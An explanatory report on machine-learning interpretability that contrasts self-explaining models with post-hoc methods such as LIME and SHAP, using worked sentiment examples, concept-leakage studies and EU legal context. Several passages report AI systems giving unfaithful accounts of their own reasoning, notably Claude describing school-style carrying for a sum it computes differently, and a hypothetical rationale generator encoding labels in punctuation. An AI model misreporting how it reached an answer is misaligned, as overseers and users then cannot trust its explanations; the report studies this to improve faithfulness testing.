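# Self-explaining models and post-hoc explanations: what separates them, and why researchers and practitioners choose differently

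## What an explanation of a model is, and who asks for one

A machine-learning model is a program that people train on examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. Given an input, such as a loan application, an X-ray or a product review, it returns a prediction, which may be a category, a number or a probability. An explanation of the model tells somebody why it returned a particular prediction. Developers can build a self-explaining model, which produces its explanation as part of making the prediction, or they can use a separate step to explain an existing model's predictions afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Some researchers have argued forcefully for self-explaining models, while people in industry mostly use post-hoc tools, though it is not clear how much the two groups really differ.

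Much of the evidence comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with text and speech, so a text example can illustrate the whole subject. A sentiment classifier is a model that takes a review and returns the probability that the review is positive. In this example, it returns 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good", and 0.1 for "not good".

On its own, "not" lowers the score of the empty text by 0.1, and "good" raises it by 0.4. If those effects simply added up, "not good" would score 0.8. It actually scores 0.1, which is 0.7 lower, because the two words interact. A decent explanation has to account for that interaction.

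One option is to replace the classifier with a model that people can read, such as a short list of word scores plus a rule that "not" reverses the word after it. People can then see the reasons for a prediction, but they are the new model's reasons, not the old one's. The other option is to keep the classifier and probe it by changing the text, observing how the score changes, and inferring what each word did. The four scores above are a small example of such a probe.

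### Black-box models

People don't need to probe a model they can read, and some models are readable. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) gives two standard examples. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, so a handful of weights shows which inputs count. A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, and a person can follow the answers to the prediction. NLP developers once worked mostly with techniques like these, according to *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020). They then moved to deep neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple units and can have billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A list of those values would not help a reader, and the intermediate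 numbers are very hard to connect to anything recognisable in the text.

A black-box model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because it is kept secret. When the cause is complexity, even the model's makers cannot follow it. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic writes that it does not understand how its Claude language models do most of the things they do. A secret model, however, may be simple. A lender might score applicants with a formula that fits on one page and refuse to show it to them, which makes it a black box to the applicants but not to the lender. Disclosure would let applicants follow the formula, but it would do very little to help anyone understand a model as complex as Claude.

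### What it takes to explain a prediction

To the person receiving it, an explanation of a prediction shows how the model arrived at its result. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) divide explaining into two parts, extracting an insight into how the system works and communicating it in terms the audience can understand. Their example is SHAP, a popular post-hoc tool that scores each part of an input by its contribution to the prediction. Computing the scores is extraction, and the scores become an explanation when they are presented in a chart with some guidance on how to read it.

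An explanation of a model's output gives the reason the model produced it. "Why did the classifier give this review 0.1?" is a different question from "Why is this review negative?", which any English speaker could answer from the review without having seen the classifier. The difference is clearest when the model is wrong. If the classifier gave a glowing review 0.1, the review wouldn't be negative, but there would still be a reason for the score, which is probably the one the developer most wants to know.

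*Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in the field, reports that researchers still don't agree on what counts as an explanation. Its survey of researchers drew 34 responses, which together named 40 distinct methods in six classes.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be good. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Many earlier papers had treated the two as the same or left unclear which one they were measuring.

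A model's explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's researchers traced what happens inside Claude when it adds 36 and 59, and found parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and another that determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, though, Claude describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn its own way of adding.

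Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful reader can't tell whether an explanation is accurate, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. Readers judge its plausibility instead. An explanation can also help people do their jobs without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

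They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the model's reasons, and believes the account. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse there than none. Later work gives this worry some support. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong. Those explanations could still be faithful, since a model can report bad reasoning accurately, but the fact that an explanation persuades people is poor evidence that it is faithful or that the answer is right.

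So researchers look for indirect tests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. Someone told that "not" reverses the word after it can guess that "not bad" will score high. Someone told that the classifier dislikes short reviews will guess wrong. In their experiment the observers were other language models, which predicted a model's answer to a slightly changed question, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

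(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' explanations of their own answers scored between 11% and 37%. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were bad enough that every observer guessed wrong. On balance, then, the explanations were informative, even though models sometimes give false ones, like Claude's story about carrying the 1. But a test of this kind can miss such errors, because someone who believed Claude's story would predict its answers to other small sums well and still be mistaken about how Claude reached them.

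Other tests rest on other assumptions, and they can disagree about the same explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find an input where the omission shows. A yes-or-no test of faithfulness is therefore probably unhelpful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

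### Who asks, and for what

How faithful an explanation must be depends on who asks for it. Developers want explanations that help them find faults. If the sentiment classifier started giving lower scores to every review that mentions a competitor, its developer would want to know which words were responsible. A plausible but false explanation would lead her to fix the wrong thing, so plausibility alone is of almost no use to developers.

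People who receive an unfavorable decision want to contest it. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as too weak. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision, and it must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". In effect, the explanation must be faithful. The court held that handing over the algorithm is not enough, but that it could be appropriate to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result. In the review example, that would mean pointing out that the score would have been 0.9 without "not". A company that claims trade secrets must show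 the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the customer's rights against the company's.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on output from a high-risk AI system.

Managers and clients have to approve a system before anyone uses it, and they tend to want reassurance. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who work with explanations of NLP models. Thirteen gave motives that the study classes, at least in part, as justifying the model's output, such as winning users' trust or complying with regulations. A data scientist at a small consultancy wanted explanations to "remove the blockage of the AI implementations" and reassure clients. This is slightly worrying, because a plausible explanation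 will reassure a client whether or not it is faithful.

Regulators also approve or forbid models, but they may not need a reason for every decision a model makes. Calderon and Reichart note that a regulator might only have to check that a model performs about equally well for two groups of people. Businesses need to know what the regulator will ask and when, and the timetable has changed. The law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that a European regulation published in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

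Scientists often care about a model only as a way of learning about something else. One group that Calderon and Reichart cite examined how an NLP model represented Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new candidate risk factor for suicidal thoughts. An explanation that only picks up a correlation can be good enough for this purpose if someone then tests the idea in a controlled study, but a defendant or loan applicant has no such follow-up to rely on.

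### Researchers, practitioners and their vocabulary

In this report, a researcher is someone who publishes work on explanation methods, and a practitioner is someone who builds, checks or runs models for an organisation's use. Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed can be sorted into these groups by job title. The researchers are research associates and a postdoctoral researcher at universities, and the practitioners are data scientists, machine-learning engineers and an "AI/ML Model Steward" at a Canadian financial firm.

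Still, many people are both researchers and practitioners. Danilevsky and colleagues wrote their survey of the research literature while working at IBM. Dhaini and colleagues count ten industry experts and five researchers in one passage, and nine practitioners and six people from research institutions in another. They don't say whom they counted differently, but it seems most likely to be a data scientist at a start-up's research and development lab, who could reasonably belong to either group.

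"Interpretability" and "explainability" have no agreed meanings. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors still distinguish the terms while others use them interchangeably. Usage depends partly on the field. Luo and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers tend to write "interpretability" and specialists in human-computer interaction "explainability", often for the same thing. Of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, seven treated the words as interchangeable. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs, and ten tied interpretability to its inner workings. Many papers instead use "interpretable" for self-explaining models and "explainable" for post-hoc methods, as Calderon and Reichart point out.

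These two ways of distinguishing interpretability from explainability can classify the same study differently. Anthropic's study of addition examined a model's inner workings, so most of the interviewees would call it interpretability. Under the other usage it is explainability, because it analyzed an existing model and is therefore post-hoc. From here on, "interpretability" and "explainability" mean the same thing, and "self-explaining" and "post-hoc" mark the distinction that matters.

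## Self-explaining models: what counts as one and how they work

A developer could replace the sentiment classifier with a short list of word scores, which people could read in full. Another option is a neural network that picks out a few words of a review and computes its score from those words alone. The selected words explain each prediction, but nobody can read the network itself. Researchers call both models self-explaining, although they offer quite different guarantees.

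### Two definitions with one name

Under the strict definition, a model is self-explaining if a person can read all of it and work out by hand what it will return for any input. Such a model is called transparent. Under the weak definition, a model only has to output an explanation along with its prediction, even if the part that produces the explanation is opaque. Every transparent model also meets the weak definition, since showing someone the model explains the prediction. Most neural networks that meet the weak definition are far from meeting the strict one.

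The usual terms hide how much of a model is transparent. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, complain that "ante-hoc" sometimes means that a model is transparent and sometimes only that the explanation and the prediction come from the same model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, object to "white-box" because often only part of the model is transparent. Their example is neural module networks, which answer a question about a passage by first composing a small program such as find-max-num(filter(find())). A reader can see that this program finds some items, filters them and returns the largest number, but not how the network came up with it.

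*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) comes closer by separating models that people can understand by looking at them from models that need explanations, either from the model itself or from an outside tool. The second category is wider than the weak definition because it includes models explained by post-hoc tools.

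Surveys tend to mix the two definitions. Calderon and Reichart put classic machine learning models, which people can often read, in the same category as concept bottlenecks and neural module networks, which are only partly readable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) covers only neural networks and sorts them into five families by whether their explanations rest on attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or rules. A reader who sees the label "self-explaining" in a survey therefore has to check the model itself to learn what a person could read in it.

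### Models that people can read whole

Logistic regression is the simplest transparent model for a yes-or-no question. It adds up fixed weights, one per feature of the input, as linear regression does, starting from a value called the bias, and then turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Each x is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The function σ turns a sum of 0 into 0.5, large positive sums into values near 1, and large negative sums into values near 0. A logistic regression with bias 0 and three weights, +2.2 for "good", −0.4 for "not" and −4.0 for the pair "not good", reproduces all four scores of the original classifier:

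| Text | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0.5 |
| "not" | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| "good" | +2.2 | 0.9 |
| "not good" | −0.4 + 2.2 − 4.0 = −2.2 | 0.1 |

Without the pair, "not good" has a sum of +1.8 and a probability of about 0.86, nearly as high as "good" alone. The earlier estimate of 0.8 came from adding changes in probability, whereas logistic regression adds the weights first and then converts the sum to a probability. Different word weights would not help, because the scores for the single words already determine them.

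So the model works because somebody who knows English added the pair to it. Its readability depends on feature design, and the work this takes grows quickly. Suppose "bad" has a weight of −2.2. Then "not bad" has a sum of −2.6 and scores 0.07, which is clearly wrong. Anyone reading the weights can spot this before a customer writes "not bad" and add another pair, which is a real advantage of a transparent model. But "hardly good" and "not very good" need handling too, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million ordered pairs. A developer must either choose a few pairs by hand or accept a list too long for anyone to read.

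Decision trees need no extra weight for an interaction, because each endpoint, or leaf, has its own value. A tree for the same example would first test whether the text contains "good". If so, it would test whether "not" comes directly before it, and return 0.1 if it does and 0.9 if it doesn't. If the text doesn't contain "good", the tree would test whether it contains "not", and return 0.4 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't. The training algorithm usually builds a tree from the top, choosing at each step the test that best separates the training examples. Someone still has to design the tests, though. A tree that can test only whether a word occurs somewhere in the text would give "good and not expensive" the same 0.1 as "not good".

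A rule list is a tree that branches on one side only. For example, a rule list might return 0.1 if the text contains "not good"; otherwise, 0.9 if it contains "good"; otherwise, 0.4 if it contains "not"; and otherwise, 0.5. Readers have to remember that each rule applies only if all the rules above it failed. Reading even small models like these takes some skill. Sokol and Vogt cite work by Bell and colleagues (2022) in which people shown a drawing of a decision tree tended to name the feature at its root as the most important, though it may not be.

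Generalised additive models keep the sum of logistic regression but replace each weight with a curve:

g(expected output) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here g is a fixed conversion, which for probabilities is the inverse of σ. If a review's length affects its score, a single weight on length would force the effect to be a straight line. A curve can rise up to fifty words and then flatten, and a reader can see this on a graph. Sokol and Vogt point out that because the effects only add, a person can study a few features at a time even when the model has many.

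Explainable boosting machines are additive models that learn their curves from many small decision trees. The training algorithm cycles through the features, each time fitting a small tree on one feature to correct a little of the remaining error. It then adds up each feature's trees to give one graph per feature. It can also add a term fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for each of a limited number of feature pairs, chosen because they reduce the error most. For "not" and "good", this term is a grid of four numbers, and it can supply the −4.0 even if no developer thought of it. Pair terms remove some of the work of feature design, but they add graphs to read, and the model still can't represent an effect that depends on three words at once.

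### Models that explain as they predict

All of these models need features that mean something to a person. The pixels of an X-ray don't, and single words often aren't enough. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, deal with this by splitting the model in two:

prediction = f(g(x))

The first part, g, turns the input x into scores for concepts that people have named in advance, such as "bone spur". The second part, f, computes the prediction only from those scores. A review model could have three concepts, "contains a negation", "contains praise" and "negates the praise", and f could be the logistic regression above, with weights −0.4, +2.2 and −4.0. Since g is a neural network, it could learn to recognise "hardly delightful" as negated praise without anyone listing the phrase. People no longer have to design the features by hand, but they also can't read how g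 computes the scores.

Koh and colleagues tried two tasks, grading knee arthritis from X-rays with 10 concepts and identifying 200 bird species from photographs with 112. For the birds, f was a logistic regression. For the X-rays it was a small neural network, so the step from concepts to grade was opaque too, although a radiologist could explore it by varying the ten inputs. If the model mistakes a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can correct that score and f recomputes the grade. Changing a score can also show why the model gave a grade, for example that it would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not found the joint space too narrow.

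Developers can train the two parts separately, with f learning from the true concepts, or train g first and then fit f to its output. They can also train both jointly, minimising the error on the final label plus λ times the error on the concepts. When λ is small, errors on the concepts have little effect on training.

These models once needed people to label the concepts in every training example. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models such as CLIP, which score how well a piece of text matches an image, have removed that need. A developer can now write or generate a list of concept names and use CLIP to score each image against it.

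For text, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a model that selects first and predicts afterwards. A generator reads the review and keeps a few of its words, the rationale. An encoder receives only those words and predicts the rating. The two train together, without any human examples of good rationales, to minimise

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped words)

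The first term favors rationales that suffice for the prediction, the second favors short ones, and the third favors phrases over scattered words. The generator would have to keep both words of "not good", since an encoder that receives only "good" would return something like 0.9. On a corpus of about 1.5 million beer reviews, the model selected "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the rationale for a five-star rating of a beer's look. Annotators had marked which sentences in 994 reviews discuss which aspect of the beer. For appearance, 96% of the words the best generator kept were in sentences marked as discussing it, compared with 81% for a model that selected words by attention.

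Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from the linear model and ask what makes it readable. They give three reasons: its inputs mean something, each weight states how much its input pushes the prediction up or down, and the contributions add without mixing. They then let the weights vary with the input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

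Each h(x) measures how strongly a concept is present in the input, and each θ(x) is the weight that a neural network assigns to the concept for that input. The pairs of concept and weight form the explanation.

Without a further constraint, they write, this model is no more interpretable than any deep network. In the running example, suppose the concepts are the two words, whose contributions must sum to −2.2 for "not good". The network could use −4.4 for "not" and +2.2 for "good", which reads as praise outweighed by a negation. It could also use −0.4 for "not" and −1.8 for "good", which makes "good" look like a negative word. Both versions give the same prediction, so training for accuracy does not favor the sensible one.

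Their remedy is a penalty that keeps the weights honest nearby:

‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

The first term is how the prediction actually changes when the input changes slightly. The second is how it would change if the weights stayed fixed (J is the rate at which the concepts change with the input). When the two agree, the model behaves like a linear model around x, and its weights can be read the same way. This approach suits images better than text because pixels, unlike words, can change slightly. If no expert supplies the concepts, the network learns its own, and people have to guess what each one represents from the training examples that activate it most. On handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens.

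The weak definition even covers SelfExplain (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021), which adds two layers to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. One layer scores the phrases of the input, and the other retrieves similar phrases from the training data. But the label comes from an ordinary output layer that uses neither, so deleting both explanation layers after training would leave every prediction unchanged. In a concept bottleneck, by contrast, the prediction must be computed from the concepts that serve as the explanation, so changing a concept can change the prediction.

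### Hard cases

None of this shows that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise" and want self-explaining models to pass the same tests as post-hoc methods. Faithfulness is trivial to prove for a small transparent model, because the explanation is the computation, but harder to prove for larger or less transparent models. Attention weights, once a popular example of built-in explanation, are disputed and have their own section.

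A decision tree with 4,096 leaves has 8,191 nodes, too many for anyone to take in, so it fails the strict definition. But if the tree is balanced, each prediction depends on only 12 questions, and listing them with their answers explains that prediction briefly and with perfect accuracy. An oversized tree is therefore self-explaining in the weak sense for single predictions, but a black box as a whole. Sokol and Vogt use large trees to argue that the line between self-explaining and post-hoc is blurry, since somebody or something has to extract the path of questions. Extraction is an extra step, but it seems more important that the path comes from the model itself, while many post-hoc tools have to infer or imitate what the model does.

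A linear model on meaningless features has the opposite problem. Suppose a logistic regression has only ten weights, but its inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent text. Its explanation might be that dimension 212 contributed +1.3. A reader could check all the arithmetic and learn nothing about the review. Sokol and Vogt also give this case, and doubt that any amount of reasoning would help the reader. The model meets neither definition in any useful sense, because an explanation has to use terms its audience understands.

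Rationales raise a subtler problem, because the generator is itself a neural network that reads the whole review. It could keep a comma whenever the review is negative and the word "the" whenever it is positive, and the encoder would soon learn this code. The rationale would be short and sufficient, and the training loss would be low, but the explanation would be worthless. The beer results make such a crude code unlikely there, but the 96% measures whether the selected words lie where people expect them, which is evidence of plausibility. The design guarantees only that dropped words cannot affect the rating except by affecting which words the generator keeps, and it does not show why the generator keeps them.

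Rajagopal and colleagues trained a new classifier only on rationales from movie reviews. With rationales from the method of Lei and colleagues, its accuracy was 71% or 74%, depending on whether the rationale had to be one continuous passage, compared with 90% with the full text. Rationales that are sufficient for the encoder trained with the generator may not be sufficient for another classifier. The generator may also have chosen poor rationales on this dataset, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

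### Concept leakage

Concept bottlenecks have a similar flaw, which researchers have studied more closely. A concept leaks when its score carries information that the concept itself does not. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a model to decide whether a digit is odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so the model should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time.

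This happened because g returns probabilities rather than a yes or no. One digit may look slightly more like a 4 than another, and the second network learned to use these small differences, which indicate roughly where an image lies among all the images. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained g before introducing the odd-or-even task, so joint training can't be the cause. A person inspecting this model would see odd-or-even predictions based on "is a 4", and any explanation drawn from that would be false.

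Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. With c for the true value of a concept, ĉ for the model's score and y for the label, there are two kinds:

- concepts-task leakage: I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y), where the score reveals more about the label than the true concept does;
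- interconcept leakage, where the score for one concept reveals more about another concept than its true value does.

In a toy task whose label is "concept 1 or concept 2", they found that leakage grew as λ shrank. At λ = 0.01, the scores for concept 1 were distributed more like the label than like concept 1. Koh and colleagues had used λ = 0.01 for their joint bird model, which misidentified 20% of the birds, compared with 24% for the model with separately trained parts. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but leakage is an obvious possible explanation for at least some of the drop in error.

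Parisini and colleagues also describe how leakage could harm a patient. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover, so during training the model may come to encode some information about spread in the score for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade then also erases or distorts that information, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to grade.

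An obvious fix is to round the scores to 0 or 1. Parisini and colleagues hold that a model with rounded concepts and separately trained parts can't leak, by definition. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the digits. Similarly, *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports that if a linear model can separate the classes using an image representation of d numbers, then with high probability it can still do so using random concepts instead, once the number of concepts is of the order of d. Those random concepts need not leak in the formal sense. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean anything, which matters more now that developers can generate long concept lists automatically.

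Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the problem to the training objective. It requires the internal value zⱼ to contain the information about concept cⱼ but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, zⱼ could encode the entire input. They add a term that pushes I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ) towards zero, so that once the true concept is known, zⱼ provides no further information about the input. In practice, a small extra component predicts zⱼ from cⱼ, and training penalises the difference between zⱼ and that prediction.

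Developers can also test for leakage directly. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given only the true concepts. For the digits, that is 69% − 50%, or 19 points. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then fall to chance accuracy, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes, and anything higher is leakage. The paper's proposed model showed no sign of leakage.

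A good result on one test can still mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed concepts-task leakage for four designs. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11, while an energy-based model scored 0.0017, seemingly the best result by far. Its score was so low because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage need not be eliminated, because concept lists in real applications are nearly always incomplete and a model confined to an incomplete list will be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 bird concepts, a model with minimal leakage identified 48% of birds correctly, while one with 500 additional unnamed channels identified 73%. The second model still responded well to corrections because its training also penalised errors that remained after the true concepts had replaced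 all of its concept scores. The five largest weights for each species were nearly the same in both models, with an average overlap of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of the minimal-leakage model.

This is a good argument for using the leaky model, but it gives less support to the model's explanations. On at least a quarter of the photographs, the leaky model was right and the other was wrong, probably because of the unnamed channels. An explanation that lists only the named concepts leaves out what decided those cases. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that a model without leakage is less accurate and can't fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list of concepts either.

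Later in 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote a paper that qualifies the defence, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). It proves that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting the proposed conditions for harmless leakage and still do much worse after someone corrects its concepts. The part of the model that makes the final prediction learns to combine particular concept scores, including mistaken ones, with the unnamed channels, so correcting one score can create a combination that never came up in training.

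They then tested bird models with 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. The training penalty from the earlier paper worked as intended once every concept was correct, but in 91% of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty on harmful steps reduced this to 51%. The average harm was small. Still, few people will check all 50 concepts, and someone who stops after correcting three can't assume that the prediction has improved.

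## Post-hoc explanations: how they are computed and what can be adjusted

Developers who keep the original sentiment classifier need a separate method to explain its predictions. Post-hoc methods compute an explanation in an extra step after the prediction, and Danilevsky and colleagues use this step to distinguish them from self-explaining models. The extra step doesn't change the model, so its predictions stay the same.

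Some post-hoc methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only a model's inputs and outputs. A customer could use one on a company's secret model if the company allowed enough queries. Other methods need access to the model's internals. Madsen and colleagues arrange methods for text by the access they require. Some only need to run the model, others need its training data, gradients or word embeddings, and the most demanding need every weight and operation. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input number changes, and computing it exactly requires access to the network.

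### LIME

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the black box near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. Divide the input into units that a person can recognise, such as the words of a review or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of units removed.
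3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a small linear model to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the black box, x is the original input and z is an altered copy. The list z′ has a 1 for each unit kept in the copy and a 0 for each unit removed. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood, so a larger σ gives distant copies more weight. Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues let g use at most K words. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so they pick them with lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refit g on those words alone.

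"Not good" has only four versions, counting the empty text, so a user can run the classifier on all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance for text, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if distance is just the number of words removed. The coefficients then depend on the width as follows:

| Width σ | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| 2 | −0.55 | −0.05 |
| 1 | −0.76 | −0.26 |

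The coefficient of "good" changes from slightly positive at σ = 10 to clearly negative at σ = 1, although the classifier and the text stay the same. At σ = 10 all four versions count about equally, so the fit averages the two effects of "good", which raises the score of the empty text by 0.4 but lowers the score of "not" by 0.3. At σ = 1 the empty text has almost no weight, so the fit mostly reflects the effect of adding "good" to "not". A linear model cannot represent this interaction, so it spreads it over the individual words. At σ = 10 it also predicts 0.27 for "not good", the text being explained, instead of the classifier's 0.1.

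Even an explanation with imprecise coefficients can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer could see from this that the classifier would fail on text from other sources.

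The method has to run the model many times. With 5,000 altered copies of the input, explaining one prediction of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees, here 1,000) took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

### SHAP

SHAP replaces LIME's rules of thumb about closeness with Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. The words are the players and the change in the score is the winnings. To find a word's share, add the words one at a time in every possible order and average the change that the word makes. For "not good" there are two orders:

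| Order of adding | Effect of "not" | Effect of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good", then "not" | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Average | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The two averages sum to −0.40, the difference between the phrase's score of 0.1 and the empty text's 0.5. They include the interaction of −0.7, split equally between the two words, which changes "not" from −0.1 to −0.45 and "good" from +0.4 to +0.05.

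For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The last bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S, and the fraction before it is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two words, every fraction is ½.

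Lundberg and Lee (2017) justify this formula with three properties in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The attributions must add up to the prediction (local accuracy), a feature that is missing from the input must get zero (missingness), and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, that feature's attribution must not fall (consistency). They show that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual weights can violate local accuracy, as the 0.27 above illustrates. But the proof takes v as given, so someone still has to decide what the model outputs when a feature is "absent".

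The exact calculation needs the output for every set of features. That is 4 runs of the model for two words, about a million for 20 words and about 10¹⁵ for 50. In practice, SHAP tools approximate. One approach samples some of the orders at random. Another, Kernel SHAP, runs the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights:

π(z′) = (n − 1) / [ (n choose |z′|) × |z′| × (n − |z′|) ]

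where |z′| is the number of units that remain. This weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, which forces the linear model to match both scores exactly. In the example it must return 0.1 for "not good" and 0.5 for nothing, and the best compromise on the two single words is again −0.45 and +0.05. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs than random sampling for similar accuracy.

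Other versions save computation by using the structure of a particular kind of model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) covers several, including one for linear models and one for deep networks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for a collection of decision trees in time that grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the trees' depth. SHAP is therefore a family of methods, only some of which are model-agnostic.

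Unlike a word in a review, the income column can't be deleted from the input of a model that expects one. Lundberg and Lee define the output without a feature as the model's average output over inputs that share the remaining features. This average is hard to compute, so many tools assume that the features are independent and replace the missing value with values from other people's records. Sarpong and Commey point out that this shortcut matches the original definition only when the features are independent.

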